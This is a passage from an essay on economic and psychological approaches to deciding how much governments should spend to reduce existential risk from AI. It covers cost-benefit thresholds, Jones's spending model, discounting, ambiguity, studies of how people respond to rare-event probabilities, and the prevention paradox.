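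The value people set on reducing small risks can't be scaled up in proportion to large ones. Someone who pays $1,000 for a small reduction in risk won't necessarily pay $100,000 for a reduction a hundred times as large, because they would have to give up food and housing. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how quickly willingness to pay falls below this proportional amount for a person with $60,000 of wealth. The table shows his results if the value people place on safety falls in proportion to their wealth, and if it falls much faster, at the high end of existing estimates.

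| Cut in the risk of dying this year | Simple multiplication | Value falls in proportion to wealth | Value falls much faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 |

Removing a tenth of a 10% risk cuts it by 1 in 100, which on these figures would be worth roughly $10 trillion to $16 trillion to Americans, not $33 trillion. Hammitt doubts even this, since a household with $60,000 could hardly spend $48,000 on safety. But the correction barely affects the threshold for the $330 billion measure. If the risk is 0.1%, removing a tenth cuts it by 1 in 10,000, and people would pay almost exactly the $1,000 per person that the measure costs. Simple multiplication can therefore show that a cheap measure is worthwhile, but it is misleading about how much more to spend.

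### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones deals with the problem by modelling how a typical American would divide their whole income between consumption and reducing AI risk over ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. Spending stays below 100% of income because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and giving it up hurts more because less is left to live on. Jones gives future generations no weight.

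In this baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the amount to 23.2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little reason to think that amount was optimal.

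The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper looks too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the policy fails the cost-loss rule. The equations appear to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years are counted as a cost, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. Spending starts to pay at a risk of about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the best amount at a risk of 10%. Jones's argument for very large budgets would then be much stronger for people who share Hubinger's view than for those who put the risk at 1%.

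This is consistent with the 0.1% threshold in the worked example, which assumes that measures remove 10% of the risk. On Jones's assumptions, $330 billion removes only about 0.4%. He chose his effectiveness figure as a plausible middle value, and nobody has measured the true one. The Delphi panel was much more optimistic. Saeri and colleagues report that assuming "pragmatic" efforts lowered the experts' average estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9%, a cut of nearly half. Even allowing for the panel's undefined measures and looser definition of catastrophe, estimates of how well precautions work differ enormously, perhaps as much as estimates of p.

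### The case without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, including 10% for AI over a century, they put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

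Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe need not kill everyone, they count only five-ninths of the American population as saved if one is averted. The package then saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate American regulators use, reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

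The weak point is again the estimate of effectiveness. To break even, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or about 3% of the 1.85% risk. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine all the ways the decade could go and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is plausible, but the thought experiment is not evidence for it. If the money were only as effective as Jones assumes, the package would not break even.

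Most of the package also has nothing to do with AI. The largest items are vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases, while AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending pays for itself if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. A government could therefore doubt nearly all claims about AI risk and still find $10 billion of research worthwhile, provided that the research does some good.

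All these calculations are for a whole country. The threshold can be much higher for a citizen or a company than for the government, because a citizen who works for a safer world bears the full burden of that work but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and a company may count only its own losses.

### What a halt would give up

For research or testing, C is mostly money. For a halt to AI development, it also includes what AI would have provided, such as economic growth and new medicines. Jones asked in an earlier paper what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for an AI that raised growth to 10% a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises the finding that the risk is worth taking only if extra consumption stays valuable to people as they become very rich, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Longer lives matter so much because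 life is also what is at risk. A person who would otherwise die of disease might reasonably accept some risk from AI in exchange for a cure.

Suppose a halt costs $10 trillion in lost output and delays medical advances that would have lowered everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point. If the halt removes half the risk from AI, it is worthwhile when that risk is above 2.6%. The lost output accounts for 0.6 points of that threshold and the delayed medicine for 2. If other countries carry on and the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 13%. A risk of one in a million is far below both thresholds. These inputs are invented, but they show how someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% could consistently favour an international halt and oppose a national one.

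AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, so stopping it could leave those risks higher. Some economists go further and argue for speeding up technology in general because the knowledge that makes the world safe would arrive sooner, but this helps only if safety advances at least as fast as danger.

Spending on safety and slowing AI down are also harder to separate than Jones's model suggests. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York makes this point in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides misdated 2023. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. A rule that a model must pass certain tests before release causes little delay if the tests take a week, but if no model can pass, the rule amounts to a halt and a government should judge it as one.

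### Waiting for better information

A government that is unsure about the risk can wait and learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Waiting saves the cost of a measure that turns out to be unnecessary, but it leaves the public unprotected in the meantime.

If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a decade, each year carries about one percentage point of it. Delaying the $330 billion measure by a year then gives up a reduction of about 1 in 1,000 in everyone's risk of death. Even on Hammitt's lower valuations, that reduction is worth almost $3 trillion, far more than the $330 billion that waiting could save. If the risk over the decade is one in a million, the lost protection is worth only about $33 million, so waiting is clearly better.

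Most of Hubinger's 10%, however, probably falls in the later years. If the risk in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, a year's delay costs about $33 billion in lost protection. Waiting is still worthwhile if the year's evidence has more than about a one-in-ten chance of showing that the measure is unnecessary. This assumes that the government can act as soon as it decides to. If it needs three years to train inspectors or negotiate a treaty, it has to start three years earlier, with worse information.

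Option value can also be a reason to delay the technology. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology slowly if its harms are irreversible. An unnecessary restriction sacrifices growth and cures while it lasts, but a government can lift it, whereas extinction is permanent. But Lashkari points out that people learn about the danger partly by adopting the technology. A complete halt would cut off some of the evidence needed to decide when to end it. Gradual release with close monitoring lets people keep learning, provided that the first serious failure is small enough to survive.

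Competition can remove the benefit of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy advanced AI before it is fully safe. In the winner-takes-all case, a competitor deploys once the prize is worth more than its investment, adjusted for the chance that the system is safe. For society as a whole, the prize should also cover the expected damage from a catastrophe. Competitors ignore that damage, so the gap between the two thresholds grows with the severity of the catastrophe. A company or country in such a race may therefore agree that everyone should wait for more evidence and still deploy early.

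### When nobody knows the probability

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the second. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

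For AI, Lashkari raises the option of considering every probability that the evidence allows and choosing the action with the best result in the worst case. If the probabilities range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the safety leaders' 25%, the choice of number makes no difference for the $330 billion measure, since both ends are above its 0.1% threshold. For a measure with a threshold of 5%, which lies within that range, the worst-case rule favours acting. Lohn's method leaves open whether an official should act on Belief or Plausibility, and under this rule the official would act on Plausibility.

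How well a measure would work is also ambiguous. If the worst case is that it does nothing, it isn't worth paying for under the worst-case rule. A halt also has bad cases, such as losing a cure or letting a less careful country take the lead. An official who applies the worst-case rule only to the dangers of AI, and uses average estimates for everything else, predetermines the answer.

The rule is most troublesome at very low probabilities. If the best guess is one in a million but nobody can exclude 1%, an official following the rule would prepare for 1%, which is ten thousand times the best guess. A milder approach is to pay somewhat more to avoid risks that are unknown or especially dreaded. Hammitt thinks this may be justified, but finds only weak evidence on how much more to pay.

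### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, even a minute chance of it can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call a willingness to follow such reasoning even to extreme conclusions "fanaticism". If each of the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate is valued at $10 million, cutting a one-in-a-million risk to them by a tenth would be worth $10 quadrillion, hundreds of times America's annual output. By the same reasoning, anyone who could invent an extinction scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of happening could claim the entire budget.

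Shulman and Thornley accept that policy based on this reasoning would go too far. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove it. They suggest basing policy on what living citizens are willing to pay. If the lives of all living Americans are valued at $3.3 quadrillion, reducing by a tenth a one-in-a-million risk that they all die is worth $330 million. That might pay for some research, but it wouldn't require most of the budget. People who care about distant generations can still persuade others to contribute. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for refuges that would help survivors rebuild, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on the refuges.

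The objection therefore has little force against a 10% estimate, because 10% is not a tiny probability and the case for acting on it doesn't depend on counting future people. It can still apply to a particular measure that lowers the risk by only a tiny amount. Someone who says their project lowers the risk by one in a billion can't justify a large grant by pointing out that the total risk is 10%. If we count only living Americans, the project is worth $3.3 million.

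### Discounting and impact assessment

Critics complain that arguments about catastrophe are not held to the tests applied to other policy arguments. The Brussels think tank CEPS argues in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) that policymakers normally compare a proposal with what would happen without it, weigh the good and bad effects, and discount future ones. People who focus on the far future, it says, in effect set the discount rate at zero, then pursue survival as their only goal and overlook AI's benefits and more tangible threats such as climate change.

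This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives. It doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley, who discount at 7% and ask only that governments extend their usual cost-benefit tests to catastrophes. Jones also discounts, though at only 1% a year. Over Hubinger's ten years, a 7% rate roughly halves the value of the benefits and so doubles the threshold for the $330 billion measure, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Over a hundred years, the same rate would raise it to about 87%. Discounting therefore hardly matters for someone who expects the danger within a decade, but it is nearly enough to rule out the measure for someone who expects the danger in a century. CEPS adds that discounting allows for the chance that a future harm never happens. An analyst who has already multiplied the loss by a 10% probability would count that chance twice by including it in the discount rate.

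Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk itself should raise the discount rate, because people can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving children, but not for the extinction of everyone. A higher chance of extinction makes saving for the future less attractive, and they conclude that it also weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. This effect is small at a risk of 10% per decade, which adds about one percentage point a year to the discount rate and reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by about a tenth. But removing a given share of the risk is nearly ten times as valuable when the risk is 10% as when it is 1%. Their model takes the risk as fixed, so it leaves out this larger effect.

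Impact assessment is the harder test for those who want action. A ministry proposing a new road has to estimate how many people will use it, and one proposing licences for AI models should likewise estimate how much of the risk they would remove, what useful products they would delay, and how many developers would move abroad. Jones assumes how effective spending would be, and Shulman and Thornley ask readers to find their own assumption plausible. This uncertainty about effectiveness hardly matters for a $10 billion research programme, which would be worth the money even if it worked very badly. But a government that accepted Hubinger's 10% would still not know whether to go ahead with a halt costing trillions until someone had estimated how much of the risk the halt would remove.

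## How people and officials respond when told a probability

The cost-loss rule requires an official to take in a probability and weigh it against a cost, but people in experiments often don't do this. They neglect rare events they have never experienced. Some treat a 1% risk as zero, while others pay far more than it is worth to avoid it. People may also change their estimate of the chance of human extinction without changing how high a priority they give it. These experiments were about small gambles, fictional military operations and extinction from any cause, so applying their results to AI catastrophe is an inference.

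### Reading the odds and living with them

A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen one have a seizure. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example to ask whether people weigh a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it.

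In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, chose between pairs of options with small real payoffs. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half had two buttons, and each press showed one random outcome from that button's option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for money. For each choice, 25 students from each group took part. The table shows four of the six choices, with payoffs in points worth two cents each.

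| Option chosen, and the alternative | Students who read the odds | Students who sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, not a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32, not 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| A 2.5% chance of winning 32, not a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4, not 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The choice in the top row is like buying insurance, since giving up 3 points avoids an average loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds gave up the 3 points, while most of those who sampled took the gamble. In all six choices, the students who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read about it, although in one choice the difference could easily have been chance.

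Part of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. The median student made 15 draws, split between two buttons, or about seven per button. The chance that a 10% outcome never appears in seven draws is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. For a 1% outcome it is about 93%. When the rare outcome was a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw it. What students saw also affected what they chose. In the insurance-like choice, all 12 who saw the large loss less often than its true probability would predict took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

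Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%. This also leads people to give rare events less weight, because such events usually haven't happened recently.

Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole gap between the groups. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it does, meaning that people see too few rare events but need not misjudge what they see. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. If a small sample is the only problem, telling people the true odds should fix it, but the fix may not last. In experiments with repeated choices, people who know that a gamble has a 1-in-20 chance of a large loss tend to avoid it at first but come to prefer it after a few rounds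 of feedback.

An official who reads Hubinger's estimate is in a similar position. The official reads the number once and then lives through many months without an AI catastrophe, which is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the official thinks the risk over a decade is equally likely to be 10%, spread evenly, or 0.1%. After five years without a catastrophe, the official should still put the probability of the 10% figure at about 49%. An official who has stopped worrying by then has greatly overreacted to the lack of a catastrophe. Smaller incidents, such as the hack of Hugging Face, happen often enough for officials to experience them, but nobody can learn the probability of extinction by living through extinctions.

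### When the average describes nobody

Even people who know the exact odds may treat a small risk as no risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability, some participants bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, a similar split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds.

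When some people ignore a small risk and others overreact to it, the average response is misleading. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% chance of losing $40, so that insurance is worth 40 cents to each of them. Sixty bid nothing and forty bid $2. The average bid is 80 cents, which suggests that the public worries about twice as much as it should. But if the government proposed a compulsory 40-cent premium, sixty people would think it a waste of money. If a campaign to reassure people halved the bids of the worried forty, the average would be exactly 40 cents, but nobody would be bidding that amount. If average concern about AI in a poll is "moderate", the respondents could likewise be a mix of people who dismiss the risk and people who think about little else.

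Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations for why some people bid nothing. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of its explanations is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold, however large the loss. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, so it can be reasonable to ignore the event unless someone else makes the information easy to get. A busy minister may be in a similar position on AI, because working out whom to believe could take weeks and might leave the minister no more certain.

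Ambiguous probabilities do not necessarily make people less willing to pay for protection. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports that in an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, many people would pay nothing whether the probability was exact or ambiguous. But when it was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those who were willing to pay offered more. This is some evidence against the idea that officials ignore estimates of AI risk simply because they are imprecise, although the participants were insuring themselves rather than spending other people's money, as officials do.

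The period an estimate covers could also affect how people respond. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is roughly 1% a year. Based on McClelland and colleagues' results, people would on average respond to a 10% risk about as much as the expected loss warrants, but would divide into two groups over a 1% risk. A government that plans one budget at a time might therefore dismiss a risk that it would take seriously over a decade. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below 1% even though it covers the whole period to 2100.

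### Extinction compared with near-extinction

How people respond to a probability also depends on how bad they think the outcome would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit for the experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

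Someone who counts only the deaths should say the step from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying is greater, because it kills four times as many people as the step from 80% to 100%. Someone who cares mostly about the lives that could follow should say the step from 80% to 100% is greater, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of people but not from extinction. Parfit held this second view and expected most people to disagree with him. Most did, but many changed their answer when the researchers changed the scenario. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

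| Scenario | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe leaves people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

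Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long run unless something prompts them to think about it. The zebra and sterilisation scenarios support the point about victims, because people presumably feel less horror when the victims are animals or when nobody dies. However, the sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder supports the point about the long run. The happy future scenario differs from the reminder because it gives people a new fact about what extinction would destroy, which could reasonably change their minds.

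People who work on or support reducing existential risk answered very differently from the public. In the ordinary scenario, 24 of 28 thought the step to extinction was the greater one. A member of this group and a member of the public could therefore agree that the chance of extinction is 10% and still disagree about how much to give up to reduce it.

The public's view seems to explain at most a small part of why governments spend so little on extinction risks, though Schubert and colleagues suggest it may contribute. In an American sample, 78% of people said extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. The case for cheap prevention also doesn't depend on valuing the distant future, since the 0.1% threshold for the $330 billion measure was calculated using only living Americans.

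### How likely extinction would have to be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority, which is close to asking for an action threshold. In a 2022 sample of 185 Americans, the median answer was 30%, and the median estimate of the actual chance of extinction within a hundred years was 5%. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median threshold was 40% and the median estimate was 15%. Both samples were small, and the questions concerned extinction in general rather than extinction from AI.

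This 30% isn't the probability at which people would start to act, because a person might want to spend a great deal on preventing extinction and still put healthcare first. The same Americans' median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risks, compared with the 2% they believed it spends now. Answers also depend on how the question is posed. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority. But when a later American sample ranked it alongside seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

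Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's thresholds. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, but first asked half of them the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million. Thinking about the city made the larger loss stand out, and the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in that group, compared with 20% in the other. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues, such as healthcare and education.

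In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. For example, they learned why a town might prepare for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Coleman and colleagues expected the training to raise the priority participants gave to extinction risk, but it didn't. It also lowered participants' median estimate of the probability of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

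People's estimates fell by more than half, but their priorities didn't change. This was an unplanned test of whether people act on probabilities. It was also an imperfect one, because the training taught people to give more weight to large losses, which may have offset the lower estimates. Still, the simplest reading of both experiments is that most people decide how much extinction matters on some basis other than its probability, and can revise their estimates without reconsidering that decision.

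### "Serious possibility"

Officials are often told about a risk in words rather than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, one of the senior CIA officials responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the others who had agreed on the wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

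Agencies have since published scales that tie words to ranges of probability, but the scales haven't solved the problem. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from evidence about how people understand such words, and readers understood these better than the scales used by American and British intelligence or by the UN's climate panel. A minister who hears that AI catastrophe is "a real risk" has even less to go on than Kent's reader had, because no agency has tied "real" to a range of probability.

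### Many numbers at once

Probability estimates can also confuse a decision-maker, especially when advisers give several different ones. In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects accounts of what his advisers told him. The head of the CIA team on the case put the chance as high as 95%, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, but some went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. After the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television (WUSF, 2014).

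Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama should have arrived at a higher probability that bin Laden was in the compound. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, a decision-maker should use their average, 69%. Similarly, if one urn has 40 red marbles in every hundred and another has 80, someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing red, and acting on any other figure would be inconsistent. A president who dreads a failed raid should give more weight to the harm from failure, not lower the probability that bin Laden is there.

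They add that the lowest estimate deserved less weight than the rest because it came from a "Red Team" ordered to argue against the evidence. Obama seems instead to have given the low numbers extra weight, or to have defaulted to 50/50, as people often do when a question is complicated.

*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this account and argues that "50/50" was not an estimate. Obama meant that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide without knowing. Lohn makes the same point mathematically by distinguishing evidence from ignorance. But Obama did order the raid. If he believed the odds were even, his threshold for ordering it was at or below 50%, so an estimate of 69% would have led to the same order. Settling the advisers' disagreement would have changed his decision only if the resulting estimate had been much lower.

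Averaging is riskier for AI estimates. Giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% yields about 13%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the choice of equal weights. An average can also be too low if the experts have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both initially see a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would probably go above 40%. AI company staff who have seen tests that outsiders haven't may be in a similar position, though sharing information could also lower their estimates.

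Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that advisers agree on one number and say how far new information might move it. An official who hears "10%, and a year of testing could take it to 2% or 30%" can better judge whether to wait for the results before acting. "10%, with low confidence" doesn't help with that choice, because low confidence may mean either that advisers expect better evidence or that they expect none.

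### Whether numbers make officials bolder

Intelligence agencies have often preferred to express likelihood in words because they worry that a number looks more scientific than it is. In 2015 America's Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages for this in its reports. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about AI risk estimates, which they call feelings dressed up as numbers. If this worry is justified, officials given a number should be more willing to act than those given a word, and less inclined to wait for more information.

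*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports an experiment with 407 national security officials, mostly military officers of about the rank of colonel. The officials read about fictional operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for going ahead and for waiting to learn more, both on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned some officials to read the probabilities as words and others to read them as percentages, for instance that intelligence analysts thought it "likely" or "65% likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location.

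Officials given numbers were no bolder than those given words. In a group of 199 who read only this version of the hostage rescue, average support for the operation was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In a larger group of 208, who read three scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance. The clearest drop in that group was for the rescue with a 65% chance. Among 1,458 members of the public surveyed online, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points. This is fairly good evidence against the agencies' worry, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from the hostage rescue.

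Numbers might have this effect because people read "likely" as meaning more than 65%. If so, the percentages changed officials' responses by correcting a misunderstanding like the one Kent found, rather than by being more precise. Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the percentages had confused people. Those who received them were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

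The effect of this caution is harder to predict for AI. In the experiment, going ahead was risky and waiting was safe. An official who sees releasing a powerful model as the risky action might become more reluctant to allow it after hearing a probability. One who sees halting AI development as the risky action might become more reluctant to order a halt, and ask for further study. Two officials who both believed Hubinger's ">10%" could therefore respond in opposite ways.

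Officials had more trouble with numbers when they had to come up with the estimates themselves. Friedman and colleagues asked the larger group, and another sample of the public, 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the gap was largest among the least accurate. The phrases may have helped because "very likely" covers anything from 80% up, whereas someone nearly sure who answers in percentages may start at 100% and come down only to 95%.

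Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. This is encouraging for questions whose answers can be checked. Officials can learn from feedback that they are too sure about Russia's economy, for example, but they can't get such feedback on their estimates of extinction risk.

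### Moderate probabilities and the coronavirus

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020) that the main mistake in early 2020 was failing to act on the risk of a coronavirus pandemic, rather than failing to predict one. In his view, few people could have known in January or February that the virus would spread across the world, but a 10% chance of a global disaster would already have been a good reason to prepare. Many journalists and officials had no action threshold, meaning a probability at which they would start preparing, and treated the lack of proof as a reason to reassure people.

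The forecasts of the time only partly fit this argument. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later, a forecast Alexander quotes. The count passed 200,000 by that date. An official who had consulted some of the best forecasters available would have heard a low probability on that question, not a moderate one. One such miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were poor, since events with a 3% probability sometimes happen.

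Whether 3% was too low to act on depends on the measure. Suppose that buying masks and tests early would have cost $1 billion and prevented a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. The purchase would have been worth making at any probability above 1%, so either estimate, 3% or 10%, would have justified it. If closing schools and workplaces would have cost $100 billion and prevented half of the same loss, it would have required a probability above 20%, which is higher than both estimates. These invented figures show that Alexander's argument works best for cheap preparations. For expensive measures, a better forecast in February would have been very valuable.

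The example also relies on hindsight. If a government prepares for every outbreak with a 3% chance of becoming a disaster, its preparations will be wasted about 32 times out of 33. Voters who see only the waste may conclude that the warnings were foolish, just as the students in Hertwig and colleagues' study stopped allowing for losses they hadn't seen. To judge the policy fairly, voters would have to compare the cost of all the preparations with the losses avoided in the one outbreak that became a disaster.

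## Why a population responds differently from a single person

Suppose each of a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from some cause each year. If the deaths are independent, like those from falls, about 1,000 people die every year, and the total is usually between 940 and 1,060. If the deaths are correlated, so that either everyone dies or no one does, there is a 97% chance that nobody dies in thirty years, and when the event does happen, all million die. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but people learn about the two risks differently, insure against them differently and ask different things of their governments.

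### Learning, insurance and political demand

When deaths are independent, one year's count is enough to estimate the risk to within about 6%. If a safety measure halves the risk, deaths fall from about 1,000 to 500 in the first year, and everyone can see that it works. For a correlated loss, in which many people die at once, it would take about 3,000 years without such a loss to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The historical record is even less informative about extinction, because anyone alive to examine it will find no past extinction, however large the risk was.

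People also learn about dangers by comparing those who are exposed with those who aren't. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would lead doctors to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause the cancers, but the healthy would smoke as much as the sick. An AI system that could kill everyone likewise leaves no unexposed group to compare.

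An insurer can easily cover the independent risk. If each of the million people pays $1,000 for a $1 million policy, the insurer collects $1 billion and pays out about that much, and a modest surcharge covers the bad years. For the correlated loss, it collects $1 billion a year but owes either nothing or $1 trillion, so it would have to hold the full $1 trillion in reserve. If the loss is extinction, nobody would be left to claim the payout. Finance ministers therefore have no market premium for extinction risk to consult, and companies face no insurer that makes better safety a condition of covering it.

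Political pressure differs for a similar reason. When a risk kills a thousand people a year, officials face bereaved families, lawsuits and news reports, and an official who reduces the deaths can take the credit. Before a correlated catastrophe, there are no victims to campaign for prevention, and if it causes extinction, no voters will be left to hold officials responsible. An official who prevents one has no visible result to take credit for.

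Many harms from AI, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, are closer to the independent kind because they affect some people and not others. Their victims can be counted and can complain, so a government that responds to complaints will tend to deal with those harms first, even if it cares equally about every expected death.

### The prevention paradox

Even when a precaution measurably benefits a population, the people who must take it may have little reason to. Rose (1981) called this the prevention paradox in *Strategy of prevention*: a measure that does a population much good "offers little to each participating individual". His examples include seat belts and immunisation. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it.

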